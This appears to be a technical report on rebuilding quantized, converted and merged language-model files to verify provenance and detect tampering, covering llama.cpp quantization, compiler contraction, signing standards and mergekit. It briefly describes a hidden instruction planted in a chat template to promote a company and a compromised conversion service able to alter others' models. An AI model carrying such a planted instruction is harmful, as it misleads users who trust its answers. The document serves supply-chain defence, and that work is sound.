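In trial rebuilds, Liu and Tsai reproduced the weights of three of the 198 sampled files by guessing the environment and taking the tensor formats from the published headers. Others may also be rebuildable, since nobody has tried most of them. The environment may not matter for 44 of the files, which include unquantized files and files in simpler 8-bit formats.

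The other 154 files use formats for which llama.cpp searches for the best scale factors, and every such format the researchers tested gave different results under different default builds. Without a record of the environment, a mismatch with one of these files doesn't show tampering.

### What the current standards cover

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that claims about a model's lineage and build environment are rarely bound cryptographically to the files they describe. Four existing formats could help bind these claims to the files, but none requires all the information a rebuilder needs.

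The model-signing format from OpenSSF produces a signed list of the hashes of a release's files. NVIDIA signs its published models this way and says users can verify the weights, configuration files and tokenizer together. The publisher may add metadata, such as the training configuration. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program for making these signatures, is still labelled alpha software. The signature covers any calibration file in the release, but doesn't link it to the quantized file made with it. The signature is what CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, calls an integrity claim in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), meaning that it attests to a model's hash but not to how the publisher made the file.

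*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer. It is one person's proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF hasn't adopted it. It defines a signed record for quantization, with hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program. The record also lists how far each layer's quantized weights are from the originals, so that a verifier can reject unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai point out that a small, targeted edit can pass such a check.

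Sharif's record has no field for the calibration file, and its example gives the recipe only as "gguf-q4_k_m". A rebuilder can use a hash of the quantizing program to recognize the right binary, but not to make an equivalent one for another computer. None of the draft's verification procedures involves repeating the quantization. This first version, from March 2026, expired in October. Liu and Tsai, who cite the August revision, still found no requirement to bind the calibration file or to describe the environment well enough to recreate it.

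CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, formally standardized in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP, the software-security foundation that develops the format, explains how to use version 1.7 for AI models in its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026). A publisher can identify a single Q4_K_M file at a particular revision of its repository and list the model it came from as an ancestor. The "formulation" section can describe the software, hardware, inputs and steps that produced a model. The format can therefore hold a complete record, but OWASP's worked example describes training rather than quantization.

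The guide's other examples also omit information a rebuilder would need. One lists Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as an ancestor without giving a revision or hash. Another identifies a chat template only by the name of its format, ChatML, so an altered template could have the same entry. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced the next version for fall 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It describes better ways to attach evidence to claims but doesn't mention quantization.

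SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, includes a format for recording how a program was built. Liu and Tsai note that its list of dependencies could include the calibration file and its build parameters could describe the environment. Both fields are general-purpose, so two publishers could fill them in differently or omit information a rebuilder needs. The researchers recommend a profile, a set of extra rules for quantized models, that would make these entries compulsory and specify their contents. They assessed version 1.0, from 2023, which OpenSSF has since updated.

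| Input | OpenSSF model signing | IETF draft, March 2026 | CycloneDX 1.7 | SLSA 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Only if in the same release | Hash and signature | Optional | Room in general fields |
| Recipe | Only what the signed file contains | Name of the preset | Optional | Room in general fields |
| Calibration file | Only if in the same release, and not linked to the result | No field | Optional | Room in general fields |
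| Tokenizer and chat template | As part of the signed files | As part of the hashed GGUF file | Optional | Room in general fields |
| Build environment | No | Program's version and hash | Optional | Room in general fields |

### A manifest for one 4-bit file

A manifest is a signed list of all these inputs. The Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B is a good example because its publisher, the Hugging Face user bartowski, already discloses more than most. The repository includes a full-precision GGUF file and the calibration file. The model card names llama.cpp release b9222 and links to the sample text used for calibration.

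Liu and Tsai propose a manifest that starts from the full-precision GGUF file. The version below also covers the conversion of the developer's checkpoint into that file.

| Field | Entry | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Released file | SHA-256 of the whole Q4_K_M file, and another of its tensor data alone | The second hash shows whether the weights match even if the metadata doesn't |
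| Checkpoint | Repository, full revision identifier, and SHA-256 of every file used in the conversion, including the model card | Links the release to the weights that somebody evaluated |
| Conversion | llama.cpp release and the exact command | Another version of the converter may write different metadata |
| Source weights | SHA-256 and download address of the full-precision GGUF file | Lets the rebuilder check the quantization separately from the conversion |
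| Recipe | Exact command, and the format of each of the 335 tensors | The name "Q4_K_M" leaves 75 of them wrong |
| Calibration file | SHA-256 and download address, plus the SHA-256 of the sample text | The rebuilder uses the file and can inspect the text |
| Tokenizer and chat template | SHA-256 of each, as stored in the released file | Reveals changes that don't affect the weights |
| Stored path | The calibration file's location, exactly as written in the metadata | A different path changes the hash of the whole file |
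| Quantizing program | llama.cpp release b9222 and the identifier of its source revision | Later releases may quantize differently |
| Build | x86-64 processor; gcc and its exact version; `-ffp-contract=off` | These affect how the program rounds numbers |
| Signature | The publisher's signature over all the other fields | Commits the publisher to one account of how they made the file |

The x86-64 processor, gcc and `-ffp-contract=off` setting come from an environment in which Liu and Tsai reproduced this file's weights. Bartowski may have used something else, and a real manifest should state the publisher's own settings. `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns contraction off, makes no difference to this file on an ordinary x86-64 build of release b9222, but if it is recorded, someone with an Arm processor will know to set it explicitly.

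Filling in the manifest wouldn't be much work for this publisher. A script could read the tensor formats from the finished file and calculate the hashes, so the publisher would mainly have to record the build settings. The source file is only about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a rebuilder could download it and repeat the quantization on an ordinary computer. The tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs of files made with it.

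If a publisher lists false inputs, a rebuild from them will normally fail to match the published file. But a publisher could truthfully list a malicious chat template, and the rebuild would reproduce it exactly. The rebuilder can catch this by comparing the template with the one in the original checkpoint. A calibration file that the publisher made has no original to compare it with, and the manifest establishes only which file the publisher used.

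## Rebuilding a format conversion or a merge

A format conversion should be easy to check, because the converter mostly copies numbers from one file to another. Merging involves more arithmetic, and some methods use random numbers.

### From safetensors to a 16-bit GGUF file

A developer's checkpoint usually consists of several files. In the example in llama.cpp's guide, which Debian distributes, the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fill four safetensors files, and separate files contain the settings and the tokenizer. llama.cpp's converter combines everything into one GGUF file:

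| Step | What the converter does | Can it lose information? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the tensors | Loads them from the safetensors files and skips any that llama.cpp doesn't use | Yes, if it skips any |
| 2. Rename them | Changes `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, for example, to `blk.0.attn_q.weight` | No |
| 3. Reorder them | Rearranges the rows of some tensors, or stacks several small tensors into a large one, depending on the model | No |
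| 4. Change the number type | Rounds most weights to the chosen 16-bit format | Yes |
| 5. Copy the tokenizer and chat template | Copies the vocabulary and template, but replaces the rules for splitting text with the name of a rule built into llama.cpp | Yes |
| 6. Write the metadata | Copies settings such as the number of layers, and adds descriptions taken partly from the model card | Yes, because it leaves some fields out |

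A step can lose information and still be repeatable, since every honest rebuilder loses the same information. But the losses matter to anyone relying on the original tests. For example, if the converter picks the wrong text-splitting rule, the model receives text split differently than it was in those tests, even though every weight is right.

The effect of step 4 depends on the two number types. Many developers publish weights in bfloat16, which uses 1 of its 16 bits for a number's sign, 8 for its scale and 7 for its digits. The older float16 format uses 5 bits for the scale and 10 for the digits, so it is more precise but covers a smaller range. Ignoring the sign, a bfloat16 weight between about 0.0000076 and 65,280 converts to float16 exactly. Smaller weights may lose digits, and those below about 0.00000003 become zero. Weights above the range become infinite, which would usually break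 the model. Most weights in a language model are well inside the range, and a publisher can avoid the problem by using bfloat16 for the GGUF file too. Converting 32-bit weights to either format rounds nearly all of them.

Liu and Tsai tested this conversion on one repository, bartowski's version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In their pilot, they couldn't reproduce this model's published 4-bit file. They downloaded a particular revision of the developer's checkpoint, along with its model card, and converted it twice on an x86-64 computer with llama.cpp release b3772, the one the publisher had named. Both runs reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly. A much newer release, b10448, produced the same tensors but different metadata.

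The matching tensors are unsurprising, because the converter rounds each weight separately and the international standard for floating-point numbers defines the correct result. Quantization gives a compiler more opportunities to affect the outcome. However, the test covered only one small model on one type of processor, and other models need different rearrangements in step 3. The metadata result applies more widely, so a rebuilder should use the publisher's release of llama.cpp, even if a newer one would produce identical weights.

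### Hashing the file or its tensors

A rebuilder who gets different metadata can still check the weights by hashing only the tensor data. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* calculates a hash for each tensor and another for all the tensor data, excluding the metadata. It can save these hashes as a list and check another file against it. If the overall hashes differ, the per-tensor hashes show which tensors to investigate.

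The program's default hash function, xxh64, gives developers a quick check for accidental errors. It isn't designed to stop an attacker from constructing a different tensor with the same hash, so a rebuilder should select SHA-256 with `--sha256`.

Tensor hashes can't reveal a backdoor in the chat template, which is part of the metadata. If someone adds a hidden instruction to Heron's template to recommend a particular company, every tensor hash still matches. The metadata also includes the tokenizer and several numbers that llama.cpp uses in its calculations, such as those used to represent word order. Changing one of them can also alter the model's answers.

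A hash of the whole file covers both the tensors and the metadata, so rebuilders should try it first. If it doesn't match but the tensor hashes do, they can compare the metadata field by field. The community script gguf-checksum, described in Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*, can hash individual metadata fields and calculate an overall hash that ignores their order in the file. A different description of the model may be harmless, but the tokenizer, chat template and any settings used in calculations have to match.

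### Engines compiled for particular GPUs

Some conversions also decide how the computer will run the model. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles a model into an engine, a file prepared for a particular type of graphics processor (GPU). TensorRT's builder, which makes the engine, usually has several ways to calculate each layer, which NVIDIA calls tactics. The builder times these tactics on the GPU and chooses the fastest combination.

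Two builds of the same model can therefore differ even on the same computer. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that when two tactics take almost the same time, random variation in the measurements can determine which one is used. Tactics often add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so engines from separate builds typically don't give bit-identical results.

To repeat the original choices, the publisher has to save some records during the first build:

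1. The publisher turns on the builder option `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE` and keeps the log and the timing cache. The log lists the available tactics for each layer and the one the builder selected. The cache records the builder's decisions.
2. The rebuilder uses the same options and edits the cache with `ITimingCache::update`, assigning the original tactic to each layer.
3. The rebuilder passes the cache to the builder, which uses the assigned tactics.

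NVIDIA says the cache is typically a few megabytes, so it is easy to publish. The rebuilder also needs the same TensorRT version and a GPU with the same compute capability (NVIDIA's label for a hardware generation), because an engine works only with those.

This procedure makes the choice of tactics repeatable, but NVIDIA doesn't promise that the engine files will be identical byte for byte. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic reported that two consecutive builds of one model produced files of different sizes. Those builds used TensorRT 5.1.2, which is very old, and didn't follow the procedure above. A publisher who wants outsiders to compare hashes should first build the engine twice with the saved cache and check that the files match.

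Engines built before TensorRT 11.0 are also harder to repeat because TensorRT could choose the number type for parts of a model. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* warned that two builds might run at different precisions. The developer now has to specify the type of every tensor. The timing cache doesn't help with TensorRT-RTX, a separate version for NVIDIA's RTX graphics cards, because timing-cache operations have no effect there, according to Docs.rs' *ITimingCache*.

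Most users can avoid the problem by checking the input model and compiling it themselves. For security, NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* tells developers never to load an engine from a source they don't fully control. An organization that runs models on many machines can build the engine on one trusted computer, sign it, and send it to the others.

### Shared conversion services

Many people use a website to convert models. One example is Hugging Face's GGUF-my-repo, which makes quantized files without requiring users to install anything. According to the llama.cpp guide, the service updates to the latest version of llama.cpp every six hours. Anyone who publishes a file made with it therefore needs to record the exact llama.cpp version used, because someone rebuilding the file a few hours later might get a newer one.

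A shared service is also an attractive target, since one break-in could affect everyone who uses it. In 2024, HiddenLayer reported a weakness in Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service that came from having to open old-format files. An attacker could submit a malicious model, take control of the service during the conversion, and then tamper with models that other people submitted later.

The attacker could also have used the service's official account, a bot that proposed changes to repositories. Model owners tended to accept its proposals without checking them. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot and found that Microsoft and Google had accepted its changes in some of their repositories. HiddenLayer saw no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness but couldn't rule it out.

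HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to close the service or add safeguards, but did not report which Hugging Face chose. The bot seems to have continued working. An undated copy of its profile, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, shows an unlabeled number, 51,307, which may be a later count of its contributions.

Hugging Face has since suffered a real intrusion through another service that handled users' files. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that attackers got in through features that ran code from datasets, then stole credentials and reached several internal computer clusters. It has closed those routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

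An independent rebuild can catch a compromised converter, provided the rebuilder doesn't use the same conversion service. Converting an old PyTorch file to safetensors normally leaves the weights unchanged, so any difference between the original and converted tensors needs an explanation. The rebuilder should open the old file on an isolated computer, because a malicious file that compromised the converter could also compromise the rebuilder's machine.

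### Averages and adapters

The simplest merge is a weighted average. For each tensor in *n* models, the merging program calculates:

**W′ = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ**

W₁ to Wₙ are the parents' versions of the tensor, and the proportions λ₁ to λₙ normally add up to 1. If a hobbyist combines 70% of Heron with 30% of its Spanish version, a weight that is 0.10 in Heron and 0.20 in the Spanish version becomes 0.13 in the merge.

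Another common merge folds an adapter into a model. Instead of retraining all the weights, developers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small tensors that describe a change to a large one. To make the change permanent, a program calculates:

**W′ = W + (α/r)BA**

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × *r* and A is *r* × 4,096. With *r* = 16, the adapter uses 131,072 numbers to describe a change to almost 17 million weights. The constant α scales the change.

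A rebuilder needs the adapter's settings file as well as its tensors, because the file stores α. It also records whether the developer used a variant of the formula that divides α by the square root of *r*. If α and *r* are both 16, the ordinary formula multiplies BA by 1 and the variant multiplies it by 4, so using the wrong formula would change much of the model.

### Merges that use random numbers

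Some merging methods start from the differences between a model and the base model from which somebody trained it. DARE (drop and rescale) discards most of these differences at random, which can reduce conflicts when several models are merged. If *p* is the share to discard, and δ is the difference for one weight, DARE replaces it with:

**δ′ = 0 with probability p, or δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p**

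The program then adds δ′ to the base model's weight. If the weight is 0.10 in Heron and 0.12 in the Spanish version, δ is 0.02. With *p* = 0.9, DARE leaves the weight at 0.10 nine times out of ten. Otherwise it multiplies the difference by ten, to 0.20, and sets the weight to 0.30. The average is still 0.12. Discarding 90% of the differences often has little effect on a model's performance.

Programs generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two honest people who use different seeds will keep different weights. When *p* is 0.9, a weight has an 18% chance of being kept in one merge and dropped in the other. If the Spanish training had changed every weight in Heron, the two merges would disagree on about 1.3 billion of the seven billion weights. A hash comparison would be useless, and so would a test of whether the differences were small.

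The publisher therefore has to record the seed. Many merging programs do their calculations with the PyTorch library, which doesn't guarantee that the same seed will produce the same random numbers in different releases, or on a CPU and a GPU. A rebuilder should also use the same PyTorch version and type of processor as the publisher.

### The order of addition

Merges without random numbers can also differ, because computers round after each addition. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are 258, 260 and so on. There is no way to store 257. When a result falls exactly halfway between two available numbers, the usual rule rounds it to the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. The order of addition then changes the answer:

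- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because the computer rounds 257 down to 256 both times.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, because it adds the two small numbers first.

Model weights are usually much smaller than 256, but the same loss happens at other scales. Dividing every number in the example by 1,024 gives a weight of 0.25 and two changes of about 0.001 each, and the computer still loses both changes if it adds them one at a time.

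Swapping the parents in a two-model average shouldn't change the result if the computer rounds each product before adding them, since *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same number. With three or more parents, the order of addition can change the result. Folding in an adapter is riskier, because each number in BA is a sum of *r* products, and a GPU may add these in a different order from a CPU. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits and rounding to 16 only at the end removes most of these differences. A few can remain where two slightly different sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and one such weight is enough to change the file's hash.

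### What mergekit records

Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used merging program, reads its instructions from a configuration file. People often copy this file onto the merged model's card, which gives a rebuilder a good start. But mergekit also has command-line options that aren't among the main fields of the configuration:

| Detail | Where the publisher sets it | What a rebuilder still needs |
|---|---|---|
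| Merging method, proportions and number type | Configuration file | Nothing more, if the file is complete |
| Parent models | Configuration file, often by name only | The exact revision and the hash of every file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Configuration file, sometimes as a general rule | Hashes of the originals and of the result |
| Random seed | Command line | The seed |
| CPU or GPU | Command line | The processor type and the versions of mergekit and PyTorch |
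| Number of weights in each output file | Command line | The number, because it changes where one file ends and the next begins |

mergekit's command-line option for the seed has no default value, so a publisher who wants a repeatable DARE merge has to choose one (Goddard, 2024, *phi-2-merge / mergekit /options.py*, a copy of part of mergekit's code). Some published configurations set the seed to 0, but Arcee AI doesn't list a seed among the main configuration fields. Setting the seed on the command line and publishing the full command is safer.

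If the chat template is set to "auto", mergekit selects the most common template among the parents, so replacing one parent could change the template without any change to the configuration. The tokenizer setting "union" combines the vocabularies of all the parents. A missing or altered parent can therefore affect the merged model's chat template and vocabulary as well as its averaged weights.

Liu and Tsai tested conversion and quantization but not merging, and Arcee AI's guide to mergekit doesn't cover whether different machines produce identical merges. Until somebody tests a merge method on several machines, a mismatch between two merges made with it is weak evidence of tampering. Publishers could run a basic test by repeating a merge on a second computer before release.

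In *Reproducibility issue*, a discussion on Hugging Face, mlabonne described trying to recreate a published merge with mergekit. The copy scored 48.54 on a public leaderboard, while the original had scored 73.3. mlabonne asked whether the publisher had taken extra steps, but the discussion ended without an answer. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a gap of almost 25 points. A missing step or a different parent model is more plausible, and hashes of the parents would have let mlabonne check for a different parent immediately.

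### Why the merged model needs its own tests

A rebuild can link a merged model to its parents, but the parents' test results don't carry over to it. For example, suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights, one after the other. The weights are 2 and 3 in one model, and −2 and −3 in the other. Both models multiply every input by 6, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Averaging their weights produces a merged model whose weights are both 0, so it outputs 0 for every input.

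The parents in a real merge usually come from the same base model, so their weights are much closer together and averaging often works. But the result is hard to predict. In the discussion that mlabonne started, another user applied the same combination of layers to a different model and got "complete gibberish". A merge could also weaken the safety training inherited from one parent, or combine abilities that the developers had tested only separately.

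Someone therefore has to test the merged model itself. The tested merge then becomes the evaluated checkpoint from which rebuilders can check later conversions or quantizations. Repeating the merge from its parents is still worthwhile because it can reveal that the publisher added an undisclosed model or edited the result before anyone tested it.

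## Rebuilding a quantized model file

Most 4-bit quantization is harder to repeat than a format conversion because the program does thousands of small calculations to decide how to round each group of weights. Two compilers may turn those calculations into slightly different instructions, which can change the weights in the finished file. On the machines that Liu and Tsai tested, one compiler setting removed almost all of these differences.

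### Integers with a shared scale

A quantization program divides each tensor into blocks, often of 32 weights. It stores one scale for the block and a small integer, or code, for each weight. To run the model, the computer multiplies the two to get an approximate weight:

**w ≈ scale × code**

Suppose a block has only four weights, 0.70, 0.55, −0.31 and 0.12, and the codes can be any integer from −7 to 7. The simplest way to choose a scale is to divide the largest weight by the largest code, which gives 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The program then divides each weight by 0.1 and rounds to the nearest integer. Three of the weights cause no trouble and get the codes 7, −3 and 1. But 0.55 / 0.1 is 5.5, exactly halfway between two codes, so a tiny change in the scale decides which one the program stores:

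| Weight | Code at scale 0.0999 | Approximate weight | Code at scale 0.1001 | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.6993 | 7 | 0.7007 |
| 0.55 | **6** | 0.5994 | **5** | 0.5005 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.2997 | −3 | −0.3003 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.1001 |

The scales differ by only 0.2%, but the two approximations of the weight 0.55 differ by almost 0.1. The two versions of the block therefore have different hashes, although neither is clearly better, because the approximations are about equally far from the true weight.

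llama.cpp's Q8_0 format follows the formula above. Each block has 32 weights with 8-bit codes and one 16-bit scale, which comes to 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K, the format of most tensors in a typical Q4_K_M file, is more complicated. Its 4-bit codes run from 0 to 15, so each block also needs an offset to represent negative weights:

**w ≈ scale × code − offset**

Eight of these blocks make a superblock of 256 weights. To save space, llama.cpp stores the blocks' scales and offsets as 6-bit integers and keeps two 16-bit numbers per superblock to convert them back. A superblock takes up 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

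### How llama.cpp chooses the scale

For Q8_0, llama.cpp sets the scale to the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 127. MXFP4, a 4-bit format, also bases its scale on the largest absolute weight, but the scale must be a power of two. Its codes stand for unevenly spaced values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. In the four-weight example, the MXFP4 scale would be 0.125, and 0.55 would become 4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

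Dividing by the largest code isn't always the most accurate method, because it represents one weight exactly at the others' expense. Changing the scale in the example from 0.1 to 0.1036 makes 0.70 less accurate but reduces the total squared error from 0.0030 to 0.0019. llama.cpp's k-quants, a family of formats from Q2_K to Q6_K, therefore search for a scale that keeps the error small. Without a calibration file, llama.cpp quantizes a Q4_K superblock in five steps:

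1. It finds the lowest and highest weights in a block and divides the range between them into 15 equal steps. This gives a first scale and a first set of codes.
2. It tries 21 variations, dividing the same range into anything from 14 to 16 steps, and rounds the weights to new codes each time.
3. For each set of codes, it calculates the scale and offset that fit the original weights best, then adds up the squared errors. Errors in large weights count for more.
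4. It keeps the variation with the smallest total error.
5. After doing this for all eight blocks, it rounds their scales and offsets to 6 bits and calculates the final codes from the rounded values.

If the publisher supplies a calibration file, llama.cpp tries 37 variations and uses the file's statistics to decide which errors count most.

The total errors compared in step 4 can be nearly equal. A model with seven billion weights has about 220 million blocks, so if llama.cpp stored every tensor in Q4_K, it would make more than four billion comparisons of total errors. Even if near ties are very rare, quantizing a model this size will produce many of them.

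### Rounding once or twice

With floating-point contraction, a compiler replaces a separate multiplication and addition with one fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only at the end. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would get two different answers for 1.23 × 1.01 − 1.24. With separate operations, it rounds the product, 1.2423, to 1.24, then subtracts 1.24 and gets 0. With a fused instruction, it subtracts 1.24 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0023. The fused answer is correct here, but a rebuilder needs the answer that the publisher's computer produced, even if it is less accurate.

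Step 3 of the scale search contains the same kind of calculation. If *x* is a weight, *c* its code and *u* the importance of its error, and Σ means adding up over the block, llama.cpp calculates the best scale as:

**scale = (Σu · Σuxc − Σux · Σuc) / (Σu · Σuc² − (Σuc)²)**

The numerator and denominator of this fraction each subtract one product from another. A compiler can fuse a multiplication with the subtraction, and can do the same when the program adds up the errors. llama.cpp does this arithmetic with about seven significant digits, so the fused and unfused results usually differ only in the last digit or so.

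Most of these differences disappear in step 5, when llama.cpp rounds the scale to 6 bits. But if two variations have almost the same total error, a change in the last digit can make llama.cpp choose the other, which has a noticeably different scale. A scale close to the boundary between two 6-bit values can also round to the other value. If the affected block has the largest scale in its superblock, the shared 16-bit number may change too, which can affect all 256 weights. Wherever the stored scale or offset changes, weights near a halfway point may get different codes, as 0.55 did in the example.

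Q8_0 avoids this problem because llama.cpp calculates each code by multiplying and then rounding to an integer, with no addition to fuse. MXFP4 should also be safe, because multiplying by a power of two is normally exact in binary and rounding the product changes nothing, but Liu and Tsai didn't test this format. Q4_0, an older 4-bit format, could still have the problem even though its scale also follows a simple rule based on the largest weight. To get each code, llama.cpp multiplies and then adds 8.5, and a compiler could fuse those operations.

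### When compilers fuse operations

People rarely choose contraction deliberately. *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021), a note about the GCC compiler, explains that GCC allows it by default for C++ and for GNU C, GCC's own version of C, but not for standard C. Even when contraction is allowed, GCC may fuse some operations and not others, and the choice can depend on the optimization level or on whether the compiler has copied one function into another. An unrelated change elsewhere in the program can therefore alter its numerical results, so a rebuilder has reason to use the publisher's exact llama.cpp release even if the quantization code looks the same in a newer one.

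Defaults also change between compiler versions. Apple's clang compiler began contracting by default in version 14, according to 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* ("BE" stands for bit-exact). 3GPP, which develops mobile-phone standards, noticed this when its developers reorganized some code and the output changed. The possible fixes they listed were turning contraction off with `-ffp-contract=off` or compiling for x86 processors even on an ARM Mac.

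Compiling for x86 can help because the original 64-bit x86 processors had no fused instruction. A compiler that has to produce a program for any such processor leaves the instruction out, even though most current ones support it. All 64-bit ARM processors (arm64), including those in recent Macs, have it. Contraction in llama.cpp's quantization code therefore depends on the release, the processor type and the compiler settings:

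| Build of llama.cpp | Does the compiler fuse operations? |
|---|---|
| Recent release on x86, default settings | No |
| Recent release on an Apple M4, default settings | Yes |
| Either of these with `-ffp-contract=off` | No |
| Older release b3772 on x86, default settings | Yes, if the computer that compiles it has the instruction |

The older release differs because its build script used `-march=native`, which lets the compiler use any instruction the build computer supports. *FP_CONTRACT OFF*, a note that developers at the French research institute Inria wrote for themselves, warns that this option can introduce fused operations. It adds that GCC ignored the C instruction for preventing them in source code. A rebuilder should therefore disable fused operations with a compiler option rather than a line in the source.

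The same problem affects software unrelated to AI. A ticket from the database company MongoDB proposes turning off contraction so that its software behaves the same on different types of processor.

### The same quantization on two computers

To measure the effect, Liu and Tsai quantized one 16-bit file, bartowski's version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on an Apple M4 computer and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. They checked that both computers had identical copies of the file. On each computer, they compiled llama.cpp release b10448 twice, once with its default settings and once with contraction off. They then used each build to quantize the model to four formats, without a calibration file.

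The first test checked whether a single computer would produce the same file every time. It covered 16 combinations of two computers, two builds and four formats, and each combination produced the same hash in all ten runs. If the same program and seemingly the same inputs produce two different files on one machine, a rebuilder should therefore suspect a changed input or faulty hardware before rounding.

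The comparison between computers gave these results:

| Format | Default builds | Contraction off |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | Different | Identical |
| Q5_K_M | Different | Identical |
| IQ4_XS | Different | Identical |
| Q8_0 | Identical | Identical |

IQ4_XS belongs to another family of formats, but llama.cpp searches for its scales too. Only Q8_0, which has no search, matched without the setting that turns contraction off. That setting reduced B, as defined earlier, from 1 to 0 for the other three formats, at least on these two machines. The x86 computer's default build already gave the same files as the builds with contraction off, so only the Mac's output changed.

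Contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, or more than two million, but most of the changes were very small. The metadata was identical. Bytes storing scales and offsets were the most likely to differ, but codes take up most of the file and accounted for 73% of the bytes that changed. Nobody can strip these differences out the way Debian's tools strip dates from packages.

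The share of differing bytes grew with model size in tests at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. For the two larger models, Liu and Tsai compared only two builds on the Mac, the default and one with contraction turned off. This was a reasonable shortcut, since at 1.5 billion weights this comparison had given exactly the same differences as comparing the two computers. Three models from one family are too few to establish a general trend.

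Turning contraction off could make the quantized model slightly worse, because the fused calculation is usually a little more accurate. Liu and Tsai measured both versions' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On passages from Wikipedia, the default version scored 10.744 and the version with contraction off scored 10.750. The increase of 0.06% was about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A loss this small would be worth accepting for a repeatable file, but they tested only one model in one format, and the loss might not be as small in 2-bit formats, which leave much larger rounding errors.

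### Rebuilding files that people already use

Even if two test computers produce the same file, a rebuilder may not be able to reproduce a file that someone else published. To test this, Liu and Tsai chose four of bartowski's repositories from their sample of popular models. Each contained a full-precision GGUF file, a calibration file, and two quantized files, one in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, so there were eight quantized files to rebuild. The model cards also named the llama.cpp releases used.

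The researchers first followed the model cards, using the named release, the published inputs and llama.cpp's ordinary preset for each format. They hashed every tensor separately and ignored the metadata. None of the four Q4_K_M files matched. Of the four Q8_0 files, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's matched.

The cards omitted the format of each tensor and the contraction setting. When the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B was rebuilt on the Mac with default settings, 140 of its 335 tensors matched. Using the publisher's tensor formats alone raised this to 193, and turning contraction off alone raised it to 260. With both changes, all 335 matched. The x86 computer didn't fuse operations anyway, so the tensor formats were the only missing detail there.

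With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64:

| Model and llama.cpp release | Q4_K_M on x86 | Q4_K_M on arm64 | Q8_0 on x86 | Q8_0 on arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, b9222 | All 335 tensors | All 335 | All 335 | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, b9222 | All 335 | All 335 | All 335 | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, b9222 | All 441 | All 441 | All 441 | All 441 |
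| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, b3772 | 170 of 339 at best | 141 of 339 | All 339 | All 339 |

The Qwen3.5-0.8B repository contains the model in 23 quantized formats. On x86, the researchers reproduced none of the 23 files from the format's name alone, but reproduced all of them after copying the tensor formats from the published files. This is the strongest evidence that a rebuild can be routine when the details are available, although the files all came from one small model and one publisher.

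The researchers also tried a model from a different developer, IBM's granite-4.2-3b, which bartowski had quantized with release b10603. By following the card, they reproduced 263 of the 363 tensors in its Q4_K_M file. Bartowski had stored the attention tensors, which help the model relate words, in 5- and 6-bit formats. After the researchers copied those choices, all 363 tensors matched. They reproduced the Q8_0 file using the card alone.

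A rebuilder can't infer these choices from another model, since bartowski had treated a different group of tensors specially in the Qwen3.5 models. The rebuilder can copy the formats from the file under test without weakening the check on the weights, because they still calculate every scale and code independently. However, they then accept the publisher's decision about how accurately to store each tensor.

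### The files that did not match

The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each differed in one tensor, and the difference was harmless. The tensor contained blocks in which every weight was zero. The largest weight in such a block is 0, so the block's scale is also 0, and converting a weight to an integer means dividing zero by zero. llama.cpp's implementations for the two types of processor turned this undefined result into different integers. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each integer by the scale of 0, so both versions give a weight of 0.

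Turning contraction off doesn't help here because no multiply-add is involved. A rebuilder can use the same type of processor as the publisher, or llama.cpp's developers could make the program always store 0 for these codes. The case also shows that B can be 1 even when two files describe exactly the same weights. Q8_0 matched on both computers in the earlier test with release b10448, so a format that matches for one model may not match for every model.

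Rebuilding the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed more seriously. bartowski made the file with release b3772, so its contents could depend on which instructions bartowski's processor supported. Liu and Tsai tried two compilers on arm64 and one on x86, each with contraction on and off. None of the six builds reproduced the file. The closest, the x86 build with contraction on, matched 170 of the 339 tensors.

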